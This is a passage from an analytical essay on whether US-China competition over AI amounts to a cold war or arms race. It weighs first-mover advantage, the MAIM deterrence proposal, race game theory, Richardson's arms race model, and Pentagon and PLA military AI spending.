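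Ding and Dafoe disagreed with scholars who think that these technologies spread quickly from leaders to laggards because private firms develop them and the fixed costs are fairly low. Neither view gives Flournoy's argument much support. If the technology spreads quickly, the first adopter's lead is short, and if it spreads slowly, the lasting advantage goes to the country with the deepest industrial base, even if its military started late.

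In fairness, her sentence about exponential advances refers to "organizing, incorporating, and institutionalizing" AI, which involves much more than buying it first. Most of her advice would also strengthen the base that Ding and Dafoe consider decisive. She wants common data systems, a digital academy, and visas for foreign engineers, pointing out that fewer than 15 per cent of eligible entries succeeded in the 2023 lottery for skilled workers' visas. This part of her case holds up, but her urgency is harder to justify. She writes that the military cannot let a critical tool from 2023 wait for the 2025 budget, whereas the evidence from electricity suggests that a two-year delay would hardly matter.

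AI may not spread as electricity did. Software spreads much faster than power stations, and Ding and Dafoe were writing before large language models came into wide use. But faster spread also helps countries that are behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Such comparisons date quickly, and they measure models rather than armies, but the American lead did not compound over that period.

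Military systems spread as well, and whoever uses a weapon first shows others what works. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds that battlefield-tested AI systems are moving between states through established routes, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already learn from one another's wars.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a race would produce a decisive winner. It takes seriously the strongest reason to think a lead might last, which is that superintelligence might secure the leader's advantage before anyone could catch up. But although very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that has only today's systems, it might not overwhelm one that is just slightly behind. A decisive advantage may therefore require a large lead, which is hard to keep because, with current security, nobody can prevent a determined state from stealing a model.

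A government that expected to lose such a race would also have reason to sabotage the leader's AI, or even attack it with missiles. Flournoy's fourth premise, that the first adopter keeps its lead, therefore weakens her conclusion. The more firmly Beijing believes this premise, the more reason it has to act before the Pentagon can become the first adopter. If both governments believed it, they could come to think AI leadership is worth fighting over.

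## What the United States and China are competing for

Most of what a country gains from good AI isn't worth a war. Better software makes a country richer, but its rivals can usually buy the software, copy it or manage without it. For AI leadership to be the kind of stake that Buzan's first condition requires, the country in second place must have reason to expect that it will be at the winner's mercy. Several well-known strategists think it does.

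### How a small lead might become decisive

The best-known version of their case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt chaired the commission that Garcia attacked, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. Later that year, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the case in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in answer to critics.

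AI companies already use models to help build the next models. If models could do all of this work, without human researchers setting the pace, progress might become very fast. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this stage an "intelligence recursion". Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked of doing ten years' research in one year or even a month, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

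A seven-month gap in AI used to mean a slightly worse chatbot, but it would matter much more once AI research is automated. Suppose one country automates its research seven months before the other, and automation makes research ten times faster. By the time the second country automates, the first will have done research that would have taken 70 months, or almost six years, at the old pace.

But if the second country follows the same path, it will still reach each stage only seven months after the leader. So the leader has to do something decisive within those seven months, such as building working weapons or stopping the other country's project. Whether it could depends on how long a recursion takes to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most projections range from months to years. If it takes three months, the leader will finish before the follower starts its own recursion,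 but if it takes three years, the follower will be well into its own by then.

A lead could also compound without recursion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from RAND, an American research organisation that helped to develop nuclear strategy in the First Cold War, describes two routes. A country that uses its AI widely collects data that improve the next system, and a country that earns more from AI can spend more on chips and power stations. In RAND's simulations, imitation and delays in investment often shrink an early lead, but past certain thresholds even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance. The simulations can't establish which outcome would occur in reality. They suggest that a follower gains far more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later. This result is uncomfortable because it gives a worried government a reason to act before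 it has proof.

### What the winner could do to a nuclear power

The last step in the argument is that better AI could lead to domination. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences, new drones and devastating cyberweapons, but they put more weight on how fast the leader could keep inventing. They think a state with a monopoly on superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

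James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts this in his chapter of a collection published by RAND and Perry World House. He argues that to escape nuclear deterrence, a state needs either a first strike that destroys every weapon the enemy could fire back or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores all at once. Thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse would have to go right the first time. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system would probably disable it only for a while, and governments can disconnect such systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled across a border, as huge quantities of drugs are, or delivered by torpedo. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American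 missile defences.

Fearon's best example is North Korea. Its population is about 7 per cent of America's, yet its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. If an economy hundreds of times larger doesn't let the United States overthrow Kim Jong Un, he sees little reason to think that AI-driven growth would let anyone conquer China.

Fearon's argument is strong against conquest but less reassuring about the period before everyone has adjusted. He accepts that AI could weaken some existing nuclear forces and that restoring them could set off a dangerous arms race. He also admits he has no answer to an AI able to brainwash the officers who control the weapons, though he adds that nuclear war might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

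Leaders may also act on mistaken beliefs. Karl Mueller of RAND writes in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could lead a government to attack first even if such a strike is technically impossible. RAND has seen something like this in exercises where participants advised the US government on a sudden AGI breakthrough. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. So governments that believe the decisive-advantage argument could see something worth fighting over even if Fearon is right that the argument is false.

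### Why both might race against their own interest

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives the larger benefit, but the other also gains by adopting the technology afterwards.

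A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. The country that wins the race gains 10 and the other gains 4. If the winner accelerated, each country loses 2 to accidents and misuse. A country that accelerates alone always wins, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

| | China keeps the baseline pace | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the baseline pace** | 7 each | US 2, China 8 |
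| **US accelerates** | US 8, China 2 | 5 each |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 7. If the damage rises from 2 to 4, accelerating against a cautious rival brings 6 instead of 7, so two cautious countries would both want to stay cautious. But against a rival that accelerates, caution brings 0 and acceleration brings 3. Fear of the other side can therefore keep both racing even when each would prefer that both stop. This matches the main finding of Abraham and colleagues that high perceived risk makes cooperation more stable but doesn't guarantee it.

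Their model assumes that the country that comes second still gains, as countries that came late to electricity did. This assumption matters a great deal for a cold war. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the loser may cease to exist as an independent power. If the payoff for coming second is −20 instead of 4, accelerating against a cautious rival is advantageous until the damage exceeds 15. Most of the disagreement about racing is about the payoff for coming second, which game theory can't determine.

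### Ferguson's atomic monopoly

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the dangerous period has already begun. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he compares it with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His main evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations, and expected others to match it within six to eighteen months. Ferguson argues that the United States therefore had a weapon that China lacked, for at least six months.

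Ferguson infers that Xi Jinping may expect an American cyberattack and decide to move first. The obvious move would be against Taiwan, to gain control of TSMC's chip factories. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and dare the United States to object. Ferguson believes such a crisis is much closer than most experts assume, and calls it potentially the most dangerous moment of "the new Cold War". He wants Washington and Beijing to agree to limit the spread of AI models as capable as Mythos.

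Ferguson makes the clearest case for a cold war in which AI itself could start the fighting, but several steps in his argument are weak. Claiming customs duties would not stop a cyberattack and could easily provoke one. His precedent, the American atomic monopoly, is also mixed. Stalin did not attack the United States during that period. He built a bomb, with help from spies, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The blockade resembles the pressure on Taiwan that Ferguson fears, but Berlin was worth a confrontation for reasons that had little to do with the bomb. Taiwan, too, mattered to Beijing long before anyone made advanced chips there.

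Ferguson also thinks press reports "almost certainly exaggerate" how much AI helped the United States in its 2026 war with Iran. American forces hit thousands of targets but could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. He argues the reports still frighten America's adversaries. That is plausible, but it makes his case depend more on Chinese fear than on American power.

### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

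Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn the temptation to sabotage a leading rival into a system of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the threatened measures as cyberattacks on foreign data centres or even physical strikes on computers and power supplies. If each government expects a bid for dominance to be sabotaged, neither should begin one.

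Hendrycks and Khoja think such threats of sabotage are practical because the data centres that train leading models are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They want governments to tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage, mainly a fully automated recursion. They also want responses to escalate in steps, so that a small act of sabotage warns of a larger one. In their view, neither side should protect its data centres so heavily that the other sees a drastic escalation. They think inspections could eventually replace much of the spying.

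One objection is that threatening sabotage gives a determined government little reason not to pursue superintelligence, since it loses the project whether it gives in or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this point to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still helps, because a country that expects sabotage must spend heavily on protection and may choose less alarming methods. If it refuses every demand, its rivals will know what it intends and can consider "sober next steps". This is a fair answer, but it means that the threat of a wider war is the real deterrent.

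Rehman and colleagues also worry that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without their proposal. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a declared policy of sabotage would change how governments act on it, since officers would have plans ready and expect to use them. Hendrycks and Khoja also write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a data centre is being used to seek dominance or to build a better coding assistant.

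David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that months or years are more likely, which gives rivals time to act. But the slower the recursion, the less reason there is to fear that a country a few months ahead will leave everyone else behind. Their argument is strongest if the recursion is slow enough for rivals to notice and stop it, yet fast enough to make the leader's advantage decisive. That may well happen, but nobody knows how long a recursion would take.

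*Against racing to AGI* takes deterrence seriously as a temporary measure. Deterrence could slow both sides down, whereas a race would speed them up, but it would not stop progress for good. If governments learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, they could enforce the threat only with missiles, which would be far more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Iran had no nuclear weapons, while China has hundreds, so the United States has good reason to hesitate before bombing a Chinese laboratory.

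Other RAND researchers would rather make it safer to come second. If a country could live with its rival getting superintelligence first, it would have much less reason to fight to prevent that. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to survive any outcome, with more robust AI infrastructure and defences against an enemy's new weapons. They don't propose winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes restraint and reassurance on both sides as well as resilience.

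MAIM is a proposal, but in operation it would look very much like a cold war over AI, with great powers attacking each other's infrastructure while trying to avoid open war. Hendrycks and Khoja conceded in 2025 that building superintelligence was not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, which suggests that governments did not yet consider superintelligence worth fighting over.

### American dominance and Chinese diffusion

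Many people who study both countries doubt that they are in the same race. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States makes "moonshot attempts" at AGI, while China cares more about practical uses and spreading AI through its economy. Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, the two guests on the Brookings podcast, started from a similar distinction.

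The governments' own documents partly support this. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and the introduction describes a race for global dominance in AI, comparing it to the space race. The plan's three parts cover removing obstacles to innovation, building data centres and their power supply, and leading abroad through exports and security measures. The prize is more ordinary than superintelligence; according to the plan, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem", meaning its companies, users and technology together, would set the world's standards and reap economic and military benefits.

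A month later China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in these areas to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It wants China to have an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

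On paper, the United States has the more confrontational aim, because dominance requires other countries to be behind, while China can meet a target for AI adoption whatever the United States does. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop individual states from obstructing a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance", a phrase Ferguson quotes. Two months later Donald Trump said he had doubts about a planned order on AI oversight because America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that.

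The contrast between an American focus on AGI and a Chinese focus on applications is easy to exaggerate. The US Action Plan also promotes the use of AI in ordinary businesses and public services. In its 2017 plan, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and some Chinese companies openly want more than useful applications. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. China's emphasis on applications may also be partly due to its shortage of advanced chips. If so, it could change when the shortage eases.

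The rivalry could be harmful even if the two countries have different aims. *Two Loops* (2026), from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, finds "divergent national strategies" but still expects the contest to shape the balance of power for decades. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* goes further and suggests that the United States is preparing for the wrong competition, and that the real one is a "diffusion marathon" to put AI to use across a country, not a sprint to AGI. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) keeps the sprint but adds a marathon, in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Countries can compete fiercely in a marathon of this kind, but it has no endpoint that one side must stop the other from reaching.

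It is harder to establish how seriously Chinese leaders take superintelligence. Ferguson cites an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in the Communist Party journal Qiushi. Chen called for more research into "potential risks from frontier technologies" and special protection for "national strategic assets". Ferguson reads this as a rational response to America's lead. He may be right, but the words he quotes mention neither superintelligence nor the United States, and a security minister could say the same about hacking or genetic engineering. Xi Jinping had told the Politburo in April 2025 that Chinese AI should be self-reliant and oriented towards applications, which fits AI Plus much better than a secret sprint to superintelligence. Neither statement shows what Chinese leaders say in private, but both make it hard to argue that Beijing publicly treats superintelligence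 as a matter of survival.

American officials come closer to saying so. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", although he also described the ultimate threat as somebody using AI to make something far worse than COVID-19. NIST, the federal standards agency, is now drafting guidance on "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". The name suggests that officials may expect very powerful systems, but it does not show what they would do if China built one first.

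Ferguson's argument, however, requires only that Beijing fear Washington will get superintelligence, not that China want it too. Showing that the two countries have different goals is a good answer to people who describe a symmetrical race, but it does much less to reassure a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage.

### How far behind China is

American models are still ahead. Estimates of the lead differ partly because some people measure it in months and others in percentages.

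The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that CAISI reports a widening gap while independent measurements show a fairly constant one, and warns that the centre probably has a political agenda. CAISI's estimate is still close to Epoch AI's average.

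In a newer comparison by Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models, so this hints at a smaller gap between the United States and China, but the comparison is between open and closed models, not countries.

The percentages make China look much closer. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. Stanford's figure is so far below Bloomberg's for much the same period that they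 can hardly be measuring the same thing. Small percentages can also mislead, because a model that gets 94 per cent of a test right makes twice as many mistakes as one that gets 97 per cent right.

The lead is better measured in months, because the decisive-advantage argument is about who reaches a given capability first and how long they have it to themselves. On the public evidence, the lead in 2026 has been between four and eight months. That is very little time to design new weapons, build factories for them and train an army to use them, though it could be enough if recursive self-improvement took only weeks.

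Tests of released models may also miss part of the lead, since companies sometimes hold back their strongest systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The gap also varies by skill. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. Military planners will care more about cyber tasks. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, in July, they found it well behind the latest leading models at these tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

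The Next Web puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out Chinese state spending, which is large. Even so, if leads in AI compounded easily, the United States should have pulled further ahead with this much more investment.

Gul adds that China's AI ability is spread over dozens of companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and the food-delivery company Meituan trained a highly popular model entirely on Chinese chips. A failure at one or two companies would not remove China from the frontier. This spread would also make it harder to hold China back by sabotage, although a true recursion would probably need more computing power than most of these companies have.

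### Democracy against autocracy

Some Americans give a different reason why the winner matters, which is that China's government is authoritarian. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the United States and its allies must "stay ahead of authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party". In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel compares AI to nuclear weapons and space flight, which became symbols of rival systems in the First Cold War. China has used AI aggressively to strengthen authoritarian rule and sells the tools abroad. He fears that if China took the lead, a brutal regime might shape humanity's technological future, so he wants the United States to seek decisive superiority.

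The difference between the two governments is real. AI lets a government watch and censor far more people than its police could by hand, and people who live under such a government have good reason to care who builds and buys the tools. But the rivalry would be a cold war over ideology only if both governments treated this difference as something to fight about.

Drexel's own evidence suggests that Washington does not treat its competition with China as a life-and-death ideological struggle. He complains that the United States has no clear vision of how a democracy should use AI, and that American technology companies often accommodate authoritarian governments abroad or actively help them. One of his remedies is a fund for democratic technology equal to 15 per cent of what China is thought to spend on authoritarian technology. The proposal is sensible, but a country in a life-and-death struggle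 would presumably have considered spending more already.

Much of today's economic competition over AI would probably continue even if China became a democracy. In the 1980s, American officials treated Japan's success in computer chips as a threat to national security, though Japan was a democracy and an ally. They pressed Japan into a trade agreement and then imposed tariffs. But nobody in Washington planned for a war with Japan over chips, because Americans did not expect Japan to use them to dominate the United States.

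Ideology matters here mostly because it affects which countries trust each other. Americans who might tolerate a British superintelligence are afraid of a Chinese one, and Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear an American one, including the survival of Communist Party rule. Trust among democracies also has limits. Hendrycks and Khoja think even a country's allies would be gravely concerned if it began a recursion, because they would suffer with everyone else if the country lost control of it.

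Fearon doubts another assumption behind the slogan, that a democracy would remain one after winning. He writes that if AI really gave its owner godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for citizens to trust even their own government with those powers.

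## Military AI and whether it is an arms race

The United States, China and Russia are all putting AI into their armed forces. This is an arms race only if each arms faster because the others do, and their purchases alone can't prove that. Each might be buying AI because it is useful, just as armies everywhere bought lorries after 1900 mostly because lorries were better than horses.

### Richardson's model

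Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race follows two countries, A and B, whose levels of arms at any moment are x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which A and B add to their arms. Three things determine each speed:

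- The terms ky and lx are reactions to the other side. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms.
- The terms −ax and −by are what Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a country has, the more they cost it, and this slows further growth.
- The constants g and h are grievances, pressures to arm that would exist even if the other side had no weapons.

If B permanently acquires one extra unit of arms, A will eventually want k/a more units, and B will respond to each of those with l/b more of its own. A full round of reactions therefore multiplies the original increase by kl/ab. If ab is greater than kl, each round is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off, but if ab is smaller, each round is larger and the build-up grows without limit.

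Two identical countries each settle at g/(a − k) units of arms. With a = 1 and g = 1, each settles at 2 units if k is 0.5 and at 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1.1, they never settle, and two countries that start with no arms have about 17 units each after ten periods and 64 after twenty. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much a slightly higher k, meaning a little more fear, matters when two countries are already close to the threshold.

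A new technology can change these equations in two ways. If drones are simply more useful than what an army had before, g rises. Doubling g to 2 in the first example doubles the resting level to 4, but the build-up still settles. If the technology also makes arms cheaper, a falls, which is more dangerous. With k at 0.9, lowering a from 1 to 0.8 on both sides removes the resting level, even though neither country fears the other more than before.

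Richardson's arms race model has generally fit real data poorly. Richardson tried it on the spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, which grew exponentially, as his equations allow. But later researchers have found little evidence that military spending follows stable equations of this kind (Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

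Smith also explains why spending figures alone can't show whether two countries are in an arms race. Their spending may grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry with friends in government, or because both are responding to a third country. On a graph, this growth looks the same as a race. Richardson was modest about his equations, which he said described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

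### Scharre's spending test

Scharre denied in 2021 that there was an AI arms race, relying on a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Under that definition, countries are in an arms race when the rivalry between them, rather than domestic pressure, makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength and shape their defence policies around each other. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

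Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race on strength and mutual attention, but he thought military AI did not meet the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. Most AI spending was private and unrelated to weapons.

In its 2026 request, the Pentagon gave autonomous systems their own budget line for the first time, worth $13.4 billion. The $5 billion of six years earlier was for AI research and development, whereas about 70 per cent of the new line was for unmanned aircraft, many of which a pilot flies from the ground. The increase, about 18 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, is therefore weak evidence of a race. Wallace's threshold also applies to a country's whole military budget. Almost any new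 budget line grows quickly at first, and this one was only about 1.3 per cent of the request.

Total defence budgets are a better test of an arms race, and the two countries' budgets have grown differently. The American request for 2026 was about $1.01 trillion, about 13 per cent more than the year before, and in January 2026 Donald Trump called for $1.5 trillion in 2027. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in 2025 and about 7 per cent in 2026, after growing by between 6.6 and 8.1 per cent in every year since 2016. Outsiders believe that China spends considerably more than it announces, but if it were answering American increases with bigger ones, the official growth rate would probably have risen at least a little.

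Wallace requires both sides to pass his threshold, and only one has. Not much of the American increase is for AI. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) notes that world military spending reached a record in 2025, but that total includes European countries rearming against Russia, so it doesn't show whether these two sides are in an arms race.

Scharre's conclusion still holds on his own test, which is based on spending, but that test suits battleships better than software. A navy that joined an arms race in 1910 had to buy steel, and the cost was visible in its budget. An army can now give commercial AI models to its whole staff for a tiny fraction of what it spends on fuel. If that helped it find and hit targets faster, its rivals might feel compelled to respond, and little of this would show up in military spending.

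Scharre saw this problem himself. He thought armies might compete to make decisions faster, and compared this to the way predators and prey evolve against each other. Each army would automate a little more to keep up, until people could no longer control the pace of the fighting. Robert Work, later vice-chair of the commission that Garcia criticised, had asked what the United States would do if its enemies' machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. High-speed trading has already caused sudden crashes in financial markets. A regulator can halt trading for everyone, but no one can do that in a war. This kind of race is harder to measure than Wallace's, and evidence for it has to come from what armies plan and why.

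### The Pentagon's strategy and its drones

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum is unusually frank about speed. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, he tells commanders that "speed wins". He also tells them that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", by which he means AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He set up seven projects, each with a single leader who must report progress every month:

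- Swarm Forge brings elite units together with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- Ender's Foundry builds simulations.
- Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant is supposed to replace fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure", a phrase that Hegseth does not explain.
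- GenAI.mil gives leading commercial models to three million soldiers and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

Hegseth repeatedly calls military AI a race, but he names no rival country in the unclassified text. He uses the phrase "AI arms race" only once, in a paragraph about replacing software components as fast as the commercial market does. He also wants soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. That deadline depends on when American companies release a model, not on China's military strength.

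Open Arsenal, by contrast, is a programme for copying or countering an enemy's new equipment within hours. It would make the United States react faster and more strongly to its rivals' actions, which is close to raising k in Richardson's first equation.

Scharre's worry about testing also applies to the new strategy. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Scharre illustrates the danger of cutting tests with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

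Replicator, an American programme to field cheap autonomous drones quickly, missed its target. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced it in August 2023 and planned to field several thousand drones within 18 to 24 months. She said its purpose was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The programme had about $1 billion over two years. By the deadline of August 2025 it had delivered hundreds of drones, the Wall Street Journal reported that September, and some had proved unreliable or too expensive to buy in quantity. A new group linked to Special Operations Command took over the work.

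Replicator was more openly a response to China than anything in Hegseth's memorandum, but it responded to the ships and missiles China had spent decades building, not to Chinese AI. Hicks wanted to counter those ships and missiles with something cheaper. Smith notes that the two sides in an arms race can build different things, as castle designers and the makers of siege engines did. The shortfall suggests that the United States was not arming at full speed, because a country that feared immediate defeat would presumably have found more than $500 million a year.

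The Pentagon now plans to combine its scattered drone programmes in an Autonomous Warfare Command. A permanent command would have its own commander and budget, and an interest in keeping both. That interest could keep American purchases growing even if relations with China improved. Wallace excluded this sort of domestic pressure from his definition of an arms race.

### What the Chinese army buys and reads

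China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes no strategy as blunt as Hegseth's, so outside researchers study its contracts. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was a little under 1 per cent of China's official defence budget, so the two militaries were spending a similar share of their budgets on AI when Scharre was writing.

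A later CSET study by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou covered 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms makers and research institutes were still the largest winners, but nearly three-quarters of the organisations with at least two awards were newer kinds of supplier, mostly private companies and universities. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the PLA had begun issuing tenders for systems that use DeepSeek's models. Like the Pentagon, the PLA adopts products from its country's commercial laboratories soon after they appear.

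Such records are incomplete, because the most secret contracts are not public and the PLA has restricted access to many of the rest. A tender also shows what an officer wants, which may be very different from what works.

Chinese military writing gives better evidence of motives. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, then at CNAS, described two events that turned Chinese strategists towards AI. The first came in 2014, when the Pentagon announced the "Third Offset", a plan to stay ahead of China and Russia with robotics and autonomy. Chinese officers studied it closely. The second came in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. To officers brought up to see Go as a model of strategy, the win suggested that a machine might one day out-think a general.

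The first of these is a reaction to a rival, and the second to a technology. Nobody can say how much each contributed. Both reactions also appear in China's 2019 defence white paper, which accuses the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" and describes a general movement of warfare towards intelligent machines.

The same literature also contains many doubts about military AI. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed 64 Chinese journal articles and found authors who worried that the PLA lacked good data, secure networks and reliable sensors. Many thought AI might misjudge a crisis and make it worse. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has few combat records for training models. Hegseth, by contrast, counts two decades of American combat data among his country's main advantages.

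Some scholars doubt that armies have the conditions AI needs to work well. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that commercial AI succeeds because companies have abundant data, many chances to train and stable laws, all of which are scarce in war. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on Ronald Reagan's missile shield for a similar reason. The shield's software would have had to work the first time, against targets whose behaviour nobody could know beforehand. If this view is right, China and the United States could both buy military AI for years and each gain much less from it than the other fears.

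### Russia's war in Ukraine

The argument about data is weaker for Ukraine, where two armies have fought over much the same ground for years with cameras in the air all day. Reuters reported that by the end of 2024 a single Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of drone video, which its developers were using to train AI.

The action and reaction that Richardson described are easy to see here. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, so both armies learned to jam the signal. One answer was to trail a thin optical fibre behind the drone, which the Russians did on a large scale in 2024 and the Ukrainians then copied. Another was software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Jamming puts strong pressure on an army to automate in this way because the gains could be large. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic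 and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, wrote in 2025 that such autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

It is uncertain how far either army has gone beyond this. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that both have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. The Ukrainian company Saker claimed that its Scout drone had attacked without a human decision. Scharre noted in CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) that nobody had verified this, though he thought the technology plainly existed. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find its own targets, though Ukraine has an interest in saying so. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) calls autonomous weapons "a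 battlefield reality" in Ukraine. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), however, cites activists who say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few places but that no army has widely used them this way.

Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Nearly everyone would call this an arms race, but it is between Russia and a much smaller country with which it is at war. It is a race between great powers only indirectly, in that Western countries arm Ukraine and Chinese factories sell parts to both sides.

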